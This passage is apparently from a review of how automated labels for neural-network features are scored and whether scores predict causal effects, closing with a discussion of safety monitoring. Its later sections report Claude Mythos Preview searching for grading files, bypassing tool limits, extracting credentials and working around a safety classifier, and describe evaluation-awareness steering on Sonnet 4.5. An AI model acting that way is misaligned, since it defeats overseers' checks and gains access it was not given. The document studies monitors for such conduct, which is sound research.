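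The non-firing texts also have to be close in meaning to the firing ones. If they are random, few of them mention animals, and "dog" and "animal" will both score almost perfectly on a dog feature. Liu and colleagues therefore have a language model write two sets of prompts, one that should activate the feature according to the label and one that is close in meaning but should not. Their input score is the harmonic mean of the success rates on the two sets. Their method averaged 91.4%, compared with 78.3% for an earlier one. But it revised each label for up to ten rounds in response to these scores, so part of its advantage may come from fitting the test.

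A good label can be outscored in its own row if two features do nearly the same thing, because each feature's label should then fit both. Columns are harder to read than rows because each entry in a column is for a different feature, and base rates differ between features. A label could therefore have a higher IoU on a common feature that it describes badly than on the rare feature it was written for.

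### People as the reference

When automatic scores disagree, researchers usually turn to human ratings. Paulo and colleagues asked people to rate, on a four-point scale, how well 81 labels fitted particular texts. The ratings had a Spearman correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing, 0.60 with simulation and 0.59 with detection. But ratings of this kind, like recall, may fail to show that a label is too broad.

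People also have trouble telling different qualities apart. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), 166 people answered questions about six aspects of the quality of explanations from a system that identifies fake reviews. Their answers about any one aspect were consistent. But many of the ratios of agreement between aspects to agreement within them exceeded the usual limit of 0.85 to 0.90, so the ratings hardly distinguished some aspects from others. The researchers kept all six, partly because earlier work treats them as conceptually distinct.

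A high agreement rate between people and models can also mislead. In *C²R*, GPT-5-mini gave the same answer as people 97.3% of the time, but the correlation was only 0.74. If both figures describe the same yes-or-no answers, they are consistent with people and the model each answering yes for about one text in 18, so most of the agreement would be on easy cases where both answered no.

Oikarinen and colleagues built a more careful reference in their crowdsourced study of image networks. They collected ratings for 1,000 neuron-label pairs. For each pair, two raters looked at each of 90 pictures and marked whether the concept was present, without seeing the neuron's activation. The researchers then calculated the correlation between these marks and the neuron's activations, so they didn't have to ask raters for a general opinion of the label.

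Their correction for the raters' 13% error rate depends heavily on the prior probability that the concept is present. They tried a prior of 1% for every picture, and a separate prior for each picture, estimated by SigLIP. Two yes votes raise the probability from 50% to 98%, from 1% to 31%, and from 0.1%, the lowest prior permitted for SigLIP, to only 4%. With SigLIP's priors, the "human" reference can therefore assign a low probability to a concept that two raters agreed was present.

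The table gives average correlations for five labelling methods on two networks, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer (ViT). The "SigLIP" columns involve no human participants.

| | ResNet, SigLIP | ResNet, people, 1% prior | ResNet, people, SigLIP prior | ViT, SigLIP | ViT, people, 1% prior | ViT, people, SigLIP prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
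| CLIP-Dissect | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| INVERT | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| MAIA | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.09 |

Oikarinen and colleagues conclude that the order of the methods was stable and that SigLIP's automatic scores are reliable. But SigLIP also helped choose the pictures, supplied one of the priors and guided Linear Explanations, the top-ranked method, so the columns with the 1% prior are the more independent check. On the ViT, they give the same order as SigLIP alone. On ResNet, Describe-and-Dissect moves from fourth place to second, though its lead over CLIP-Dissect is within the noise. Linear Explanations still comes first on both networks, by a little more than one standard error if we treat the averages as independent.

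The correction also assumes that raters make mistakes independently of each other. If two people both mistake a salamander for a lizard, the correction wrongly treats their votes as independent evidence. The 13% comes from five neurons with clear concepts such as "lizard", and vaguer labels would probably produce more errors.

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, avoid relying on opinions about labels by matching features to concepts that annotators have already marked in pictures. They then test each match on pairs of synthetic pictures that differ in exactly one attribute. Of the measures they evaluated, only their own reliably distinguished trained autoencoders from untrained ones.

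### How often measures with the same name agree

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) made a much larger comparison, using language model benchmarks, in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analysed 48 of them. They grouped the benchmarks by the concept each is supposed to measure, then checked whether benchmarks in the same group ranked the models alike.

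Benchmarks of the same capability mostly agreed with one another, but they were not distinct from benchmarks of other capabilities. Rankings on reasoning benchmarks agreed with rankings on knowledge benchmarks about as well as with one another, perhaps because both depend on a general ability. Safety benchmarks of the same concept often disagreed, and correlations within the refusal, bias and unsafe-content detection groups were frequently close to zero or negative. Desai and colleagues caution that this does not necessarily mean the benchmarks are bad, since a concept such as bias may have several unrelated parts.

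Some benchmarks seem to measure something other than what they were designed to measure. In one question from BBQ, a test of social bias, Maria and John often go to the gym, and the model has to say who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons poorly, and accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks.

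In a regression on the correlations between benchmarks, sharing a format had a larger coefficient (0.275) than sharing a concept (0.138). When the researchers classified formats only by whether a language model was the judge, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the one for concept fell to about zero. Most label scores also depend on a language model as judge, so their agreement may reflect a shared format more than a shared concept. However, these figures come from rankings of models and may not carry over to rankings of features.

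Label scores with the same name can also measure different things. In Paulo and colleagues' fuzzing test, the judge checks words that the researchers have marked. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* describes a version that hides some words and tests whether the originals would activate the feature. The meaning of "faithfulness" varies even more. Li and colleagues use it for the size of a unit's effect on the output, which doesn't involve a label. In *Semantic Regexes*, it means whether the label fits the text that the model writes when researchers amplify the feature. A unit with a large effect and a wrong label would score high on the first measure and low on the second.

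## Does a high score predict what the feature does in the model?

Most of the scores above compare a label with the texts on which a feature fires. To have criterion validity, a score must also predict a separate outcome. For anyone who wants to steer or edit a model, the relevant outcome is how the model's output changes when they change the feature.

### A perfect label on a feature with no effect

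Suppose two features, A and B, each have the value 1 on French text and 0 elsewhere. A later layer ignores A and uses B to determine whether the model answers in French.

| | A | B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| French text, nothing changed | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| French text, A set to zero | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| French text, B set to zero | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The label "French text" gets a perfect score for both features on IoU, correlation and detection, but removing A changes nothing. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives an algebraic version of this example, in which a regression of the output on A's activity has a slope of 1 but the effect of changing A is 0.

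Collecting more text would not help. Suppose that the output is

output = c × A + (1 − c) × B

for some unknown number c. A and B are equal in every natural text, so the output is the same whatever c is. Setting A to zero on a French text changes the output by −c, which could be nothing, a large drop or even a rise. Guo and colleagues prove a general version of this. If an intervention moves the activations in a direction in which natural inputs never vary, then without further assumptions about the model, no statistic computed from natural activations and outputs can fix the size or the sign of the effect. The same limit applies to explanation scores computed from ordinary text.

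### Ablation, interchange and steering

There are three common ways to test the causal claim by changing the unit:

- *Ablation* sets the unit to zero, or to its average value, and tests what the model can no longer do.
- An *interchange intervention* gives the unit the value it has on a different input. For example, a model completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If a neuron carries the year, giving it the value it has on "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001.
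- *Steering* pushes the model's activations along the unit's direction while the model writes. The formula is h′ = h + αm × v, where h is the original activation, v is the direction, m is typically the unit's highest activation, and α is a strength that the researcher picks.

The methods can produce different results for the same unit. Ablating one feature at a time misses causes that have a backup. If the output in the French example were the larger of A and B, removing either feature alone would change nothing, but removing both would stop the French answer. Strong steering can push a model into a state that no text would produce, so an effect found there may never occur in normal use. An interchange intervention uses only values that the unit takes on real inputs, and it tests whether the output changes to a particular predicted answer, not just whether it changes.

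### Swapping the neurons of GPT-2 XL

Huang and colleagues ran an early test of this kind on the labels that GPT-4 wrote for GPT-2 XL's neurons. Their earlier check of precision and recall covered labels with simulation scores of at least 0.8. These labels had an average F1 of 0.56, compared with zero for labels paired with random neurons, so they did contain information. But F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with the simulation score, so within this group a higher score did not indicate a better label, although the narrow range of scores, from 0.8 to 1, would weaken any correlation.

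For the intervention test, they took labels for a few common concepts, such as numbers, verbs and locations, which together cover about 80,000 neurons. They chose tasks that depend on each concept, such as converting miles to kilometres, putting a verb into the past tense or naming a country's capital. They then ranked the neurons by their score for the relevant label, swapped the values of the top-ranked neurons together, and counted how often the model gave the answer the swap should produce.

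On most tasks, neurons chosen by their labels did about as well as randomly chosen ones, though labels about numbers did better than chance on numerical tasks. Neurons chosen because they activated strongly on the concept's words and weakly on the test's other words did far better than those chosen by label or at random. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that tracked the concept best accounted for about 80% of the causal effect. In this experiment, a neuron's activity was therefore a useful guide to its effect, but its label was a poor way to predict that activity.

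Huang and colleagues found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the answer as expected. Even a correctly labeled neuron might fail this test, because the model spreads the concept over hundreds of neurons. Failing one task also doesn't rule out success on another, though Huang and colleagues argue that each failure should lower confidence in the label.

### Interpretability and steering in 90 autoencoders

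Wang and colleagues tested whether autoencoders with more interpretable features are also better for steering models. They trained 90 autoencoders on three language models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. They scored each autoencoder's interpretability by a language model's average detection accuracy over 1,000 of its features.

To measure steering, they took 100 features from each autoencoder and amplified each one at six strengths while the model answered ten instructions. They used five instructions to pick the best strength and the other five to test it. A judge gave each answer 0 to 2 points for containing the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three, so an answer that scores zero on any of them gets zero overall.

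The autoencoders' interpretability and steering scores had a Kendall's tau of 0.298, with a 95% interval from 0.16 to 0.42. Ignoring ties, the more interpretable of two autoencoders was also better for steering in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Tau was highest, at 0.54, for autoencoders with about 50 active features per token, and was −0.22 for those with about 520. Each of these last two figures comes from only 15 autoencoders, and the negative one could easily be due to chance.

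Most of the features steered badly, so Wang and colleagues looked for a better way to choose them. They amplified each feature, measured how much the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens changed in either direction, and kept the features that caused large changes. The table compares this method with using all the features and with an earlier method that also selects features by their effect on the output.

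| Average steering score, out of 2 | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All features | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Earlier output-based selection | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Selection by change in confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

Selecting by effect at least doubled the score, although even 0.399 is low out of a possible 2. The researchers tried several groups of features per autoencoder and kept the best, which may make their method look somewhat better than it is.

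The paper's summary says that the correlation between interpretability and utility vanishes after this selection. That claim rests on a tau of −0.069 between interpretability and the percentage *gain* from selection, which shows that interpretability does not predict which autoencoders benefit most from selection. An autoencoder that steers well before selection has less room for a large percentage gain, so interpretability could still matter among the best features.

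The study also compares whole autoencoders, so it can't show whether high-scoring features within one autoencoder steer better than low-scoring ones. Noise in either score would also have lowered the correlation.

### A feature that never fires but can still steer

A weak link between the two scores makes sense if they test different parts of the autoencoder. A label describes when the encoder makes a feature fire, while steering uses only the feature's decoder direction. The partly frozen autoencoders discussed earlier also separated the two.

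*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* gives examples of features that point in the right direction to steer a concept but don't fire when the concept is present. It uses a toy model that squeezes 32 known concepts into eight numbers and represents 22 of them well. It trains autoencoders on those numbers and counts a concept as recovered if some feature's direction has an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.90 with the concept's direction. A well-trained autoencoder recovered all 22 concepts, but for two of them the matching feature never fired in 500 inputs that contained the concept. A deliberately degraded autoencoder recovered 18, and the matching feature never fired for three of those.

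Nearly all of these failures have the same cause. When concepts rarely occur together, the toy model saves space by storing two of them in exactly opposite directions. The autoencoder learns one feature for the line they share, and because a feature's value can't be negative, it fires for only one of the two concepts. For example, feature 78 matched concept 8 with a similarity of 0.9997 but never fired on it. It fired every time on concept 1, which was stored in the opposite direction.

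Ablating feature 78 on inputs containing concept 8 had no effect. But subtracting the feature's direction from the activations raised the output for concept 8 by about 310 times the average change in the other concepts' outputs. Feature 78 is therefore very effective for steering the model towards concept 8, even though it is useless for detecting it. A label based on the feature's activations would name concept 1 and get a near-perfect score, but it wouldn't mention the effect on concept 8.

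The paper's abstract gives a more alarming figure, that up to 77% of recovered features in the degraded autoencoder had no causal effect. It comes from an earlier run in which 17 of the 22 closest matches had no causal effect, but only one of those matches met the 0.90 standard. In a small test on GPT-2 with 83 concepts and a standard of 0.5, seven concepts had a match, and one of the seven matching features never fired. Seven matches are too few to estimate how often this happens in real models.

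### How well activity predicts the size of an effect

Guo and colleagues made larger measurements on real models, using one autoencoder each for GPT-2, Llama 3.1 8B and two sizes of Gemma 2. They tested eleven tasks, such as naming capitals, giving antonyms and adding numbers. For each task they searched for features whose activity was statistically related to the probability of the right answer, which is how many researchers find features to intervene on. They then used a regression on the activity to predict each feature's effect.

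They compared these predictions with an estimate from the model's gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes as each activation changes:

estimated effect = average over prompts of Δ(H) · ∇F(H)

Here H is the list of activations, Δ(H) is the change the intervention makes to it, and ∇F(H) is the gradient of the output F. Computing the gradient takes one backward pass per prompt, the same calculation used to train networks. The estimate was almost exactly right for small steering steps.

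For the features their search had selected, the typical effect by this estimate was 2.8–4.6% of the size the regression implied. When they ablated single features and the output changed, the gradient had correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 91–97% of cases, compared with 17–35% for the regression.

The regression was right less than half of the time, which is worse than guessing, partly because Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of no change as wrong. It made many such predictions because it used only a feature's activity on the last token of each prompt, and many features fire only on earlier tokens. Averaging a feature's activity over all tokens removed most of the predictions of no change, but the regression still overstated the effects.

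In one example, Gemma 2 9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the next word after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the feature that the search ranked first barely changed this probability, while removing the one it ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. Guo and colleagues picked this example after seeing the results, but it is consistent with the overall pattern. In 28 comparisons, the gradient identified the feature with the largest steering response 16 times, the search's ranking did so three times, and the regression once.

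The gradient has limits too, because it describes only the effects of small changes. When the researchers steered at five times a feature's highest activation, most effects differed from the gradient estimate by more than half of that estimate. The estimate is therefore no substitute for testing the effect of strong steering at full strength.

### Features for single words

In the simplest case, features that track a word also affect the model's prediction of that word. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied features that respond to one word and its variants. They removed each feature wherever it fired and measured the change in the word's *logit*, the raw score a model gives each possible next token before converting the scores to probabilities. For comparison, they removed other features with similar activation strengths.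 They ran 208 layer tests, covering nearly every layer of five language models, some with two autoencoders. In 178 of them, removing the single-word features lowered the logit significantly more than removing the comparison features.

The effects are real but mostly small. In the two smaller Gemma models, the average change ranged from −0.006 in early layers to −0.262 in late ones. These effects would lower the odds of the word by about 0.6% and 23%, respectively, if nothing else changed. Features for numbers had a larger average effect (−0.522) than features for ordinary nouns (−0.063).

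Part of the reason may be what the test measures. When a feature fires on the word "black", the logits at that position are for the *next* word, so the test measures whether the feature makes the model more likely to write "black" again. A feature for a word probably has other effects that matter more, such as helping to predict what the word describes. Cho and colleagues also selected features whose directions resembled the model's representation of the word, which already made an effect on that word more likely. Still, in eight of the nine settings where they checked, these features had larger effects than others whose directions were equally close to that representation.

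The effect also depends on the autoencoder. After an ablation, the word's rank among the possible next tokens stayed within twice its original rank for 96–98% of features from LlamaScope, a set of autoencoders for Llama models, but for only 62–71% of features from GemmaScope on Gemma 2. Those autoencoders belong to different language models, which could explain the gap. A fairer comparison matched 627 words across two kinds of autoencoder on the same Gemma models, and features from one kind had clearly larger effects on later layers. Two features with the same accurate one-word label can therefore differ in how much the model depends on them.

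### Effects that change with the context

Even a feature with a large effect may not have the same effect everywhere. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) looked for features in Gemma 2 2B that were active in at least 90% of the examples of a task, such as copying the word that followed an earlier phrase or applying a rule stated in the prompt. They tested four tasks with each of three autoencoders. In all 12 combinations, removing the selected features together lowered accuracy, and by more than removing the same number of similarly active features. In one case, removing nine selected features cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine similarly active ones left it at 93.6% on average.

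They then removed one feature at a time in up to 64 contexts and recorded how every logit changed. If a feature always pushes the output the same way, the logit changes should point in roughly the same direction across contexts. Only three of the 239 features from these tasks met that standard, as did 25 of the 10,632 features linked to facts about cities and countries.

A list of promoted words could never describe a copying feature, because the feature has to promote "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another. A phrase such as "copies the word that came next last time" might describe it. The factual features were somewhat more orderly, and the effects of about 19% of them stayed within a few directions. Hoang and colleagues used strict criteria, and more than half of the features in each group fitted none of their categories. The study is therefore better evidence that uniform effects are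 rare than it is about how the other features behave.

On one prompt, a feature can affect the output as its label claims, then push the output in a different direction on the next. Passing a test on a single prompt therefore doesn't show that the label's causal claim holds on others.

### Labels written from the output

If labels based on inputs predict effects poorly, one remedy is to write labels from the effects. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, propose two ways of doing this:

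- *VocabProj* multiplies the feature's direction by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final activations into logits. The result has one number per token, and the 50 highest and 50 lowest show which tokens the direction should promote or suppress. This takes a single matrix multiplication, but it skips every layer between the feature and the output.
- *TokenChange* runs the model on 32 short random texts with and without amplifying the feature, and lists the tokens whose logits change most. This is a real intervention.

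In both cases, GPT-4o mini turns the list of tokens into a label.

The main example is a feature that fires on sentences about competition in business and finance. Amplifying it makes the model write about war. Neither "business competition" nor "war" describes the feature well alone, but together they suggest that it helps produce phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested the labels on thousands of features and neurons from four language models. For the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature according to the label and five that should not. The label passed if the feature's average activation was higher on the first five. This test is lenient because a label that is much too broad could pass. For the output test, they had the model write 12 short texts with the feature amplified and 12 with each of two randomly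 chosen features amplified. They then asked a judge which of the three sets the label described, so a random guess would be right a third of the time.

Labels from activating texts generally did better on the input test, while output-based labels did better on the output test, often by large margins of up to 15 to 30 percentage points. Combining both kinds of evidence usually gave the best results on both tests. The output-based labels also helped find inputs that activate features previously thought never to fire, so they may be especially useful for rare features.

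Texts from random features, like shuffled labels, are easy to rule out, so passing the output test is weak evidence that a label is precise. The researchers also adjusted the amplification until every feature changed the model's predictions by about the same amount. This makes the comparison between features fair, but a feature with almost no influence in normal use can pass if it is amplified enough. The test shows the direction of a feature's effect, but researchers would still need to ablate the feature on ordinary text to learn whether that effect matters.

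Liu and colleagues estimated how often a feature's input label and output label differ. Of 250 features in Gemma 2 2B, 215 had labels of both kinds that passed their tests. In 70.7% of those, the two labels had different meanings. Most of the differing meanings were related. For example, one feature fires on text about tourism and promotes destinations such as Malibu and Kauai. In about 7% of the features, the researchers could not connect the two labels. One of these fires on "progress" and promotes British words such as "whilst" and "enquiry".

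These labels can help in choosing features to steer with. For 500 pairs of a concept and a feature, Liu and colleagues had a language model read both labels and judge whether the feature would work. Selecting features this way raised the steering score by 23.2% over using them all, averaged over different shares of features kept. By the same measure, it did 30.5% better than the earlier output-based selection method from Wang and colleagues' comparison, so that method must have done slightly worse here than no selection. Because the earlier method succeeded in one study and failed in another, any such method is probably worth checking on the model and features at hand.

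### Uses that need only an input label

People who write labels from activating texts can fairly reply that they meant to describe when a feature fires, not what it does. "French text" correctly describes when feature A fires, even though A does nothing to the output. Guo and colleagues take a similar view of discovery scores. They consider the scores useful for finding candidate features, but think any claim about an intervention needs evidence about that intervention.

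This reply justifies every use that only reads the feature. A researcher can search for features about a topic, use one to find French passages in a large collection, or describe what kinds of text a dataset contains. Feature A would work perfectly for all of these. The reply also justifies the common practice of using labels to draw up a shortlist, as long as someone then tests the features on it.

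It does not cover steering, editing a model or removing knowledge from it, or explanations of behaviour, such as the claim that a model answered in French *because* a feature detected French. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* recommends a separate check for each direction of use. A feature meant for monitoring must fire when the concept is present, and a feature meant for steering must move the output as intended. The paper also recommends repeating the checks whenever someone retrains the autoencoder. Guo and colleagues' gradient estimate allows a first causal check of the shortlist with little compute, so researchers with full access to a model have little reason to rely on the label alone.

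## Which safety claims can a high score support?

Getting from a label to a decision about deploying, monitoring or trusting a model takes a series of further inferences, and any of them can fail. If a claim needs five inferences, and each has a 90% chance of holding given that the earlier ones do, the chance that all five hold is 59% (0.9⁵).

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, sort such inferences using Judea Pearl's causal ladder. The lowest rung is for associations, the middle one for the effects of interventions, and the top one for counterfactuals, such as whether a particular answer would have been different if a feature had been switched off. Evidence from one rung does not justify a claim on the next, and label scores belong on the lowest. In their example, even an intervention on a model's activations that changes how often it refuses requests supports a claim only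 about the prompts tested, not about new jailbreaks.

Safety researchers make four kinds of claim about features: that a feature can be used to monitor for a harmful concept, that it shows why a model acted as it did, that changing it will change the model's behaviour, and that no feature for the harmful concept exists. The first three require finding the right feature among a very large number.

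### An invented audit

In a hypothetical example, an auditor searches 100,000 labelled features for ones about deception. Ten features really are about deception, and the labelling process correctly labels 90% of them. It also mislabels 1% of the other features as being about deception.

| | Labelled "deception" | Labelled something else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| About deception | 9 | 1 | 10 |
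| About something else | 1,000 | 98,990 | 99,990 |
| Total | 1,009 | 98,991 | 100,000 |

The auditor gets a list of 1,009 features, but only nine (0.9%) belong on it, even though the labelling is 99% accurate on this question. For half of the list to be right, the process could mislabel only about one in 11,000 of the features that don't belong on it.

This is the base-rate problem again, except that the rare thing is a kind of feature instead of a kind of input. High scores for individual labels don't solve it. A feature that fires on stage magic but is mislabelled "deception" could still get a good detection score, because a judge would easily tell texts about stage magic from random ones.

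The list is still useful. One in 112 features on it was about deception, compared with one in 10,000 in the whole set. At five minutes per feature, a person could check the list in about 84 hours, while the whole set would take more than 8,000.

If a further test keeps 90% of the real deception features on the list and 5% of the others, about eight real ones and 50 others remain, so 14% of the shortened list is real. Another test with the same error rates would raise this to about 74%, but only if the two tests' errors are independent. A second label score from the same judge might accept the conjuring-trick features again. Intervening on the feature is a better second test because it measures something different.

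### Why the best scores fall when repeated

With 1,009 candidates, an auditor would naturally start with those that have the highest scores. Those scores are probably too high. Choosing the highest scores also favours features whose errors happened to be positive. If true scores and errors are roughly normally distributed, then

expected new score = average + reliability × (observed score − average)

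The detection scores for Pythia in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* averaged about 0.62, with a standard deviation of about 0.06 and a reliability of 0.178 when the researchers drew new example texts. The ten highest-scoring of 250 such features would average about 0.75, but the same ten should average about 0.64 on a new draw.

Picking the label with the highest score inflates that score even when all the labels are equally good. If 1,009 labels each have a true accuracy of 0.70, and a judge tests each on 100 texts, the best will score about 0.85 by luck. Searching more features raises this figure without making any label better. The auditor can avoid the problem by testing the chosen features on new texts and reporting only the new scores. The same precaution applies when someone tries many features and reports the one with the largest steering effect.

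### A feature as a monitor

The claim that a feature can monitor for a harmful concept requires these inferences:

| Inference | Support from a label score | Further test |
|---|---|---|
| The label fits the feature on the texts tested | Direct, if the score counts both kinds of error | Fresh texts, after choosing the feature |
| The label also fits on the text the monitor will read | Some, if the test texts were similar | Real transcripts, including attempts to evade the monitor |
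| The feature fires when the model does the harmful thing, and not only when harm is the topic | None | Matched transcripts in which the model reads about the act, writes fiction about it, or does it |
| The feature catches most cases of the act | Weak | Cases that people found without using the feature |
| Reviewers can handle the false alarms | Weak | The alarm rate on ordinary traffic at the chosen threshold |
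| No simpler monitor works better | None | A comparison with other classifiers |

When a feature is used as a monitor, the label's precision is the share of inputs fitting the label that the monitor catches, and the label's recall is the share of alarms that concern the labelled concept. Both count as only weak support in the table because they concern texts that fit the label, while the monitor is meant to catch harmful acts.

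Anthropic ran a monitor of this kind on Claude Mythos Preview and described it in the model's April 2026 system card, a published report on its testing. An automated process built pairs of texts with and without concepts such as deception and reward hacking (getting a high score by unintended means), then used the pairs to find matching features. The team then sampled transcripts from training and flagged those in which a feature's highest activation was in the top 1% compared with a reference set.

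If the sampled transcripts resemble the reference set, each feature flags about 1% of them even when nothing is wrong. Twenty features would together flag about 18% (1 − 0.99²⁰) if their flags were independent. A Claude-based program therefore grouped the flagged transcripts and discarded groups in which, for example, the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction. People reviewed the most worrying groups that remained.

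In one flagged episode, a "strategic manipulation" feature fired while the model searched the file system for information about how its task would be scored, and the model eventually found files with the grading criteria. In another episode, features for stealthy investigation and bypassing security fired as the model got around the limits of its tools to run shell commands. Reviewers could confirm both episodes by reading the transcripts, so neither finding depended on the labels being right.

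Anthropic presents these episodes as case studies and as evidence that such monitoring can be useful. The account of the method doesn't report how many flags were correct or how many bad episodes the method missed. The evidence therefore supports using features to find transcripts worth reading, but not relying on them as an alarm.

### Features against probes

The usual alternative is a *probe*, a classifier that researchers train on a model's activations using examples already marked as harmful or harmless. A simple probe raises an alarm when

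v · x + c > 0

where x is the list of activations, and training chooses the weights v and the constant c. A standard feature with an alarm threshold t uses the same kind of rule, w_i · x + b_i > t. The best possible linear probe must therefore separate the examples at least as well as any single feature, since v could equal w_i. In practice, a probe trained on few examples may miss the best weights or learn an accident of its training set. A feature might then do better, especially on unfamiliar text.

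The published evidence is mixed. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) describes work by Bricken and colleagues on an artificial dataset about biological weapons, in which probes built on features sometimes beat ordinary probes when they combined information from several tokens. Other positive results came from Google's Gemma models. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that the ordinary classifiers in that comparison used only the last token's activations. The apparent advantage of features shrank when *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* added probes that combined information from all the tokens.

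These classifiers learn from examples and never use the labels, so better performance from features would not validate the labels. Probes can also be unreliable. Anthropic built one to detect when Mythos Preview recognised that it was being tested, and found that the probe was noisy and that its results correlated only weakly with those of another interpretability method.

If people can name a harm in advance and collect examples of it, a probe is the obvious monitor to try first. Features are more useful when nobody knows what to look for. Lamsiyah and colleagues also see a role for features in exploring beyond predefined tasks.

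### A feature as the reason for an action

An explanation of something a model has already done needs more evidence than a monitor, because it makes a claim about a cause:

| Inference | Support from a label score | Further test |
|---|---|---|
| The feature was active when the model acted | Not needed, since researchers can measure it | None |
| The label is right in this transcript | Some, if the test included similar transcripts | Edits that should and should not switch the feature off |
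| The activity concerns the model's own conduct, not just the topic | None | Matched transcripts in which someone else does the same thing |
| The feature affected the action | None | Ablate the feature at that point and sample many continuations |
| The feature was a main reason for the action | None | The same test on rival features and on combinations |

In one Mythos Preview episode, a user asked for a signed code change, but the model lacked the credentials to sign it. When the user objected that it had done so before, the model searched for credentials and tried to extract them from another program's memory. Features for security risks and unsafe code fired, as did features for persisting after failure and finding a fallback. Anthropic concluded that the model represented its actions as sensitive, but found no clear evidence that it represented them as explicitly wrong. Anthropic speculated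 that a drive to finish the task had outweighed the risks.

In a second episode, a safety classifier blocked the model from putting a dangerous permission setting into a script. The model instead left a gap where the user could add the setting later. Features for secrecy, evasion and policy violation fired, although the text mentioned none of these. Anthropic also used an activation verbalizer, a model trained to describe single activations in sentences, which described the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic interprets the features as tracking the act of getting around a check, without indicating that the model considered this wrong.

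The label "policy violation" therefore fits both a deliberate violation and a sincere belief that the workaround was allowed. A laboratory would need to respond differently to each, but a detection score can't distinguish them.

This ambiguity matters more once labels reach people who did not do the research. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that Anthropic's tools found features related to concealment and strategic manipulation. That is accurate, but a reader who doesn't know how features get their names could easily take it as a finding about motive.

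### Changing a feature to change the behaviour

A label score supports only the first inference in this chain:

1. The feature responds to the labelled concept. A score supports this on the texts tested.
2. Changing the feature affects the model's output. This needs an intervention, with random features of the same strength for comparison.
3. The effect has the expected sign. This needs tests in both directions and at several strengths.
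4. The effect also occurs in new situations. This needs prompts that played no part in choosing the feature or the strength.
5. The change does no serious harm elsewhere. This needs tests of the model's other abilities and behaviour.
6. The effect survives further training. This needs a repeat of the tests on the final model.

The third inference failed in the search for credentials. Anthropic found that strongly amplifying the feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" reduced the search, often because the model stopped and refused, although the label would lead a reader to expect more unsafe behaviour. Weakening the feature also reduced the search, but the model then pursued the task by ordinary means. In some other settings, moderate amplification increased the bad behaviour before refusals took over at higher strengths. The sixth inference is also doubtful, because the effects of individual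 features often changed during training.

A feature may not be the best way to steer a model either. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a benchmark in which researchers steer a model to answer in a chosen language. A direction computed from ordinary activations scored 84.5, while one computed from autoencoder features scored 42.3. The two directions came from different layers, which may explain part of the gap.

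Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) contains a more complete chain of evidence. The team trained an autoencoder on the model's middle layer and compared an early version of the model with the final one. On tests meant to tempt the model into misconduct, the features whose activity had increased most included some with labels such as "fake or suspicious content". This raised the possibility that the model behaved well partly because it recognised the tests.

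A language model wrote most of the labels, and people wrote some of the labels for features of particular interest. Both used the texts that activated each feature and the words it promoted. The card's account of this work includes no explanation scores for the labels, and most of its evidence comes from interventions.

The team inhibited 14 directions one at a time: ten features and four directions derived from contrasting prompts, such as one describing a test and one describing an ordinary conversation. On 100 artificial scenarios, the unmodified model never misbehaved and said in more than 80% of cases that it was being tested. Inhibiting any of the directions made such remarks less common. Misbehaviour rose to 8–9% at most, and for most directions it was 1–5% or stayed at zero. Inhibiting ten random features at the same strength produced no misbehaviour, so the rise was probably not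 just a result of disturbing the model.

The 8–9% figure is probably inflated, because it is the highest of 14 results and the team had adjusted the strengths to make the effects visible. The effect also varied between tests, from a few percent on 50 scenarios about research sabotage to zero on scenarios about financial crime. The team also checked 1,000 unmodified answers from an earlier version of the model. Among answers that did not mention a test, the features predicted misbehaviour only weakly, so they explain little of how the model behaves without an intervention.

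The argument relies partly on the labels. Anthropic considered whether the directions mixed recognition of tests with ethics itself, in which case inhibiting them would weaken the model's ethics directly. It could not rule this out, but thought it less likely because neither the prompts nor the examples for the features suggested it. That reasoning assumes the examples show everything that matters about a feature. One reason for caution is that the feature whose activity had increased most on the financial crime tests was one the team had labelled by hand as "Sexual/NSFW roleplay". The feature may respond to role-play more generally, which would make the label too narrow.

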